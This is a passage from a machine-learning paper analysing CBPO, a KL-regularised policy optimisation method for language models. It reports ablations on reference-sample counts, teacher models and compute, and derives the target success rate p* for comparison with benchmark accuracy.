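The 2.9-point improvement from 8 to 32 samples is more than twice CBPO's largest lead over the best competitor in the groups that use only stored data, only fresh data, or both. Most responses in CBPO's buffer come from other policies, so the improvement fits the earlier analysis, in which a wrong constant distorts the policy unless the responses come from the current policy.

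The estimate of log Z is worst on hard problems. For 37% of the training problems, at most one of 24 reference responses was correct, and on these the 95% error bound for log Z averaged 2.9. Multiplied by β, this is 0.58 in units of reward, more than half the reward range. On problems where all 24 responses were correct, the corresponding figure was 0.03.

With a fixed budget of 40 responses per problem, more reference samples leave fewer fresh responses. Accuracy was 37.23% with 8 reference samples, 40.65% with 20, 44.56% with 24 and 42.26% with 32. The split also affected when training began and how often the policy generated new responses, so these results don't establish 24 as the best number in general. The schedule clearly matters, since the run with 8 reference samples and 32 fresh responses scored five points lower than the run in the table that estimated Z(x) from 8 samples and used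 only 16 fresh responses.

Even with full replay and the reference samples fixed, increasing the fresh responses from 8 to 32 per problem raised accuracy from 42.15% to 46.43%.

Accuracy also depended on which teacher model generated the stored solutions, although CBPO's target doesn't depend on this. On a smaller set of problems, accuracy was 42.80% with solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, 43.72% with a 7-billion one and 44.31% with a 32-billion one. Combining all three sets gave 44.98%, but also tripled the number of stored solutions. We'd expect accuracy to depend on the source of the solutions when a model can't fit every response perfectly.

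Reusing data didn't save much computation in this set-up. On the small model, full CBPO took 119 GPU-hours, DAPO 118, TBRM 117 and offline DPO 107. PPO took 233 because it also trains a critic. Generating short answers takes little computation, so avoiding it saves little. The savings could be much greater for long sessions with tools, which these experiments don't include.

There is less evidence outside mathematics. After maths training, scores on coding, instruction-following and science tests fell by between 0 and 0.51 points. In a separate experiment on general chat with a learned reward model, CBPO scored 8.1% on Arena-Hard v2 and 6.91 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.5% and 6.35 for PPO.

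### Accuracy is not distance from π*

A higher benchmark score doesn't mean a model is closer to π*. In the CBPO experiments, PPO, DAPO, GSPO and REINFORCE++ ran without a KL penalty, so the best policy for their objective answers correctly whenever it can. CBPO's target at β = 0.2 is less extreme.

We can calculate part of that target without summing over every possible text. If π_ref solves a problem with probability p, and rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, π* solves it with probability

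p* = p exp(1/β) / [1 − p + p exp(1/β)].

At β = 0.2, a problem that π_ref solves 5% of the time has p* ≈ 0.89. With CBPO's extra reward of 0.1 for readable wrong answers, p* is between 0.83 and 0.89, depending on how many wrong answers are readable. A model that solved this problem 99% of the time would score higher on the benchmark than π*, but it would have overshot the target.

Experimenters could therefore estimate p for each training problem from reference samples and compare the trained model's success rate on that problem with p*. This would show which problems training undershoots or overshoots on. Cheng and colleagues already measured success rates before and after training for five groups of problems that differed in difficulty, and used them to choose the number of reference samples.

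A matching success rate would be only partial evidence that the model has reached π*, because π* also keeps the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers the same as under π_ref. A model that always wrote the same correct solution could have the right success rate and still be far from π*. A further test would be to check whether log(π/π_ref) is equal for several correct responses to the same problem, as it should be under π*. CBPO already stores the reference log-probabilities, so this test would need only one more pass of the trained model over responses in the buffer.
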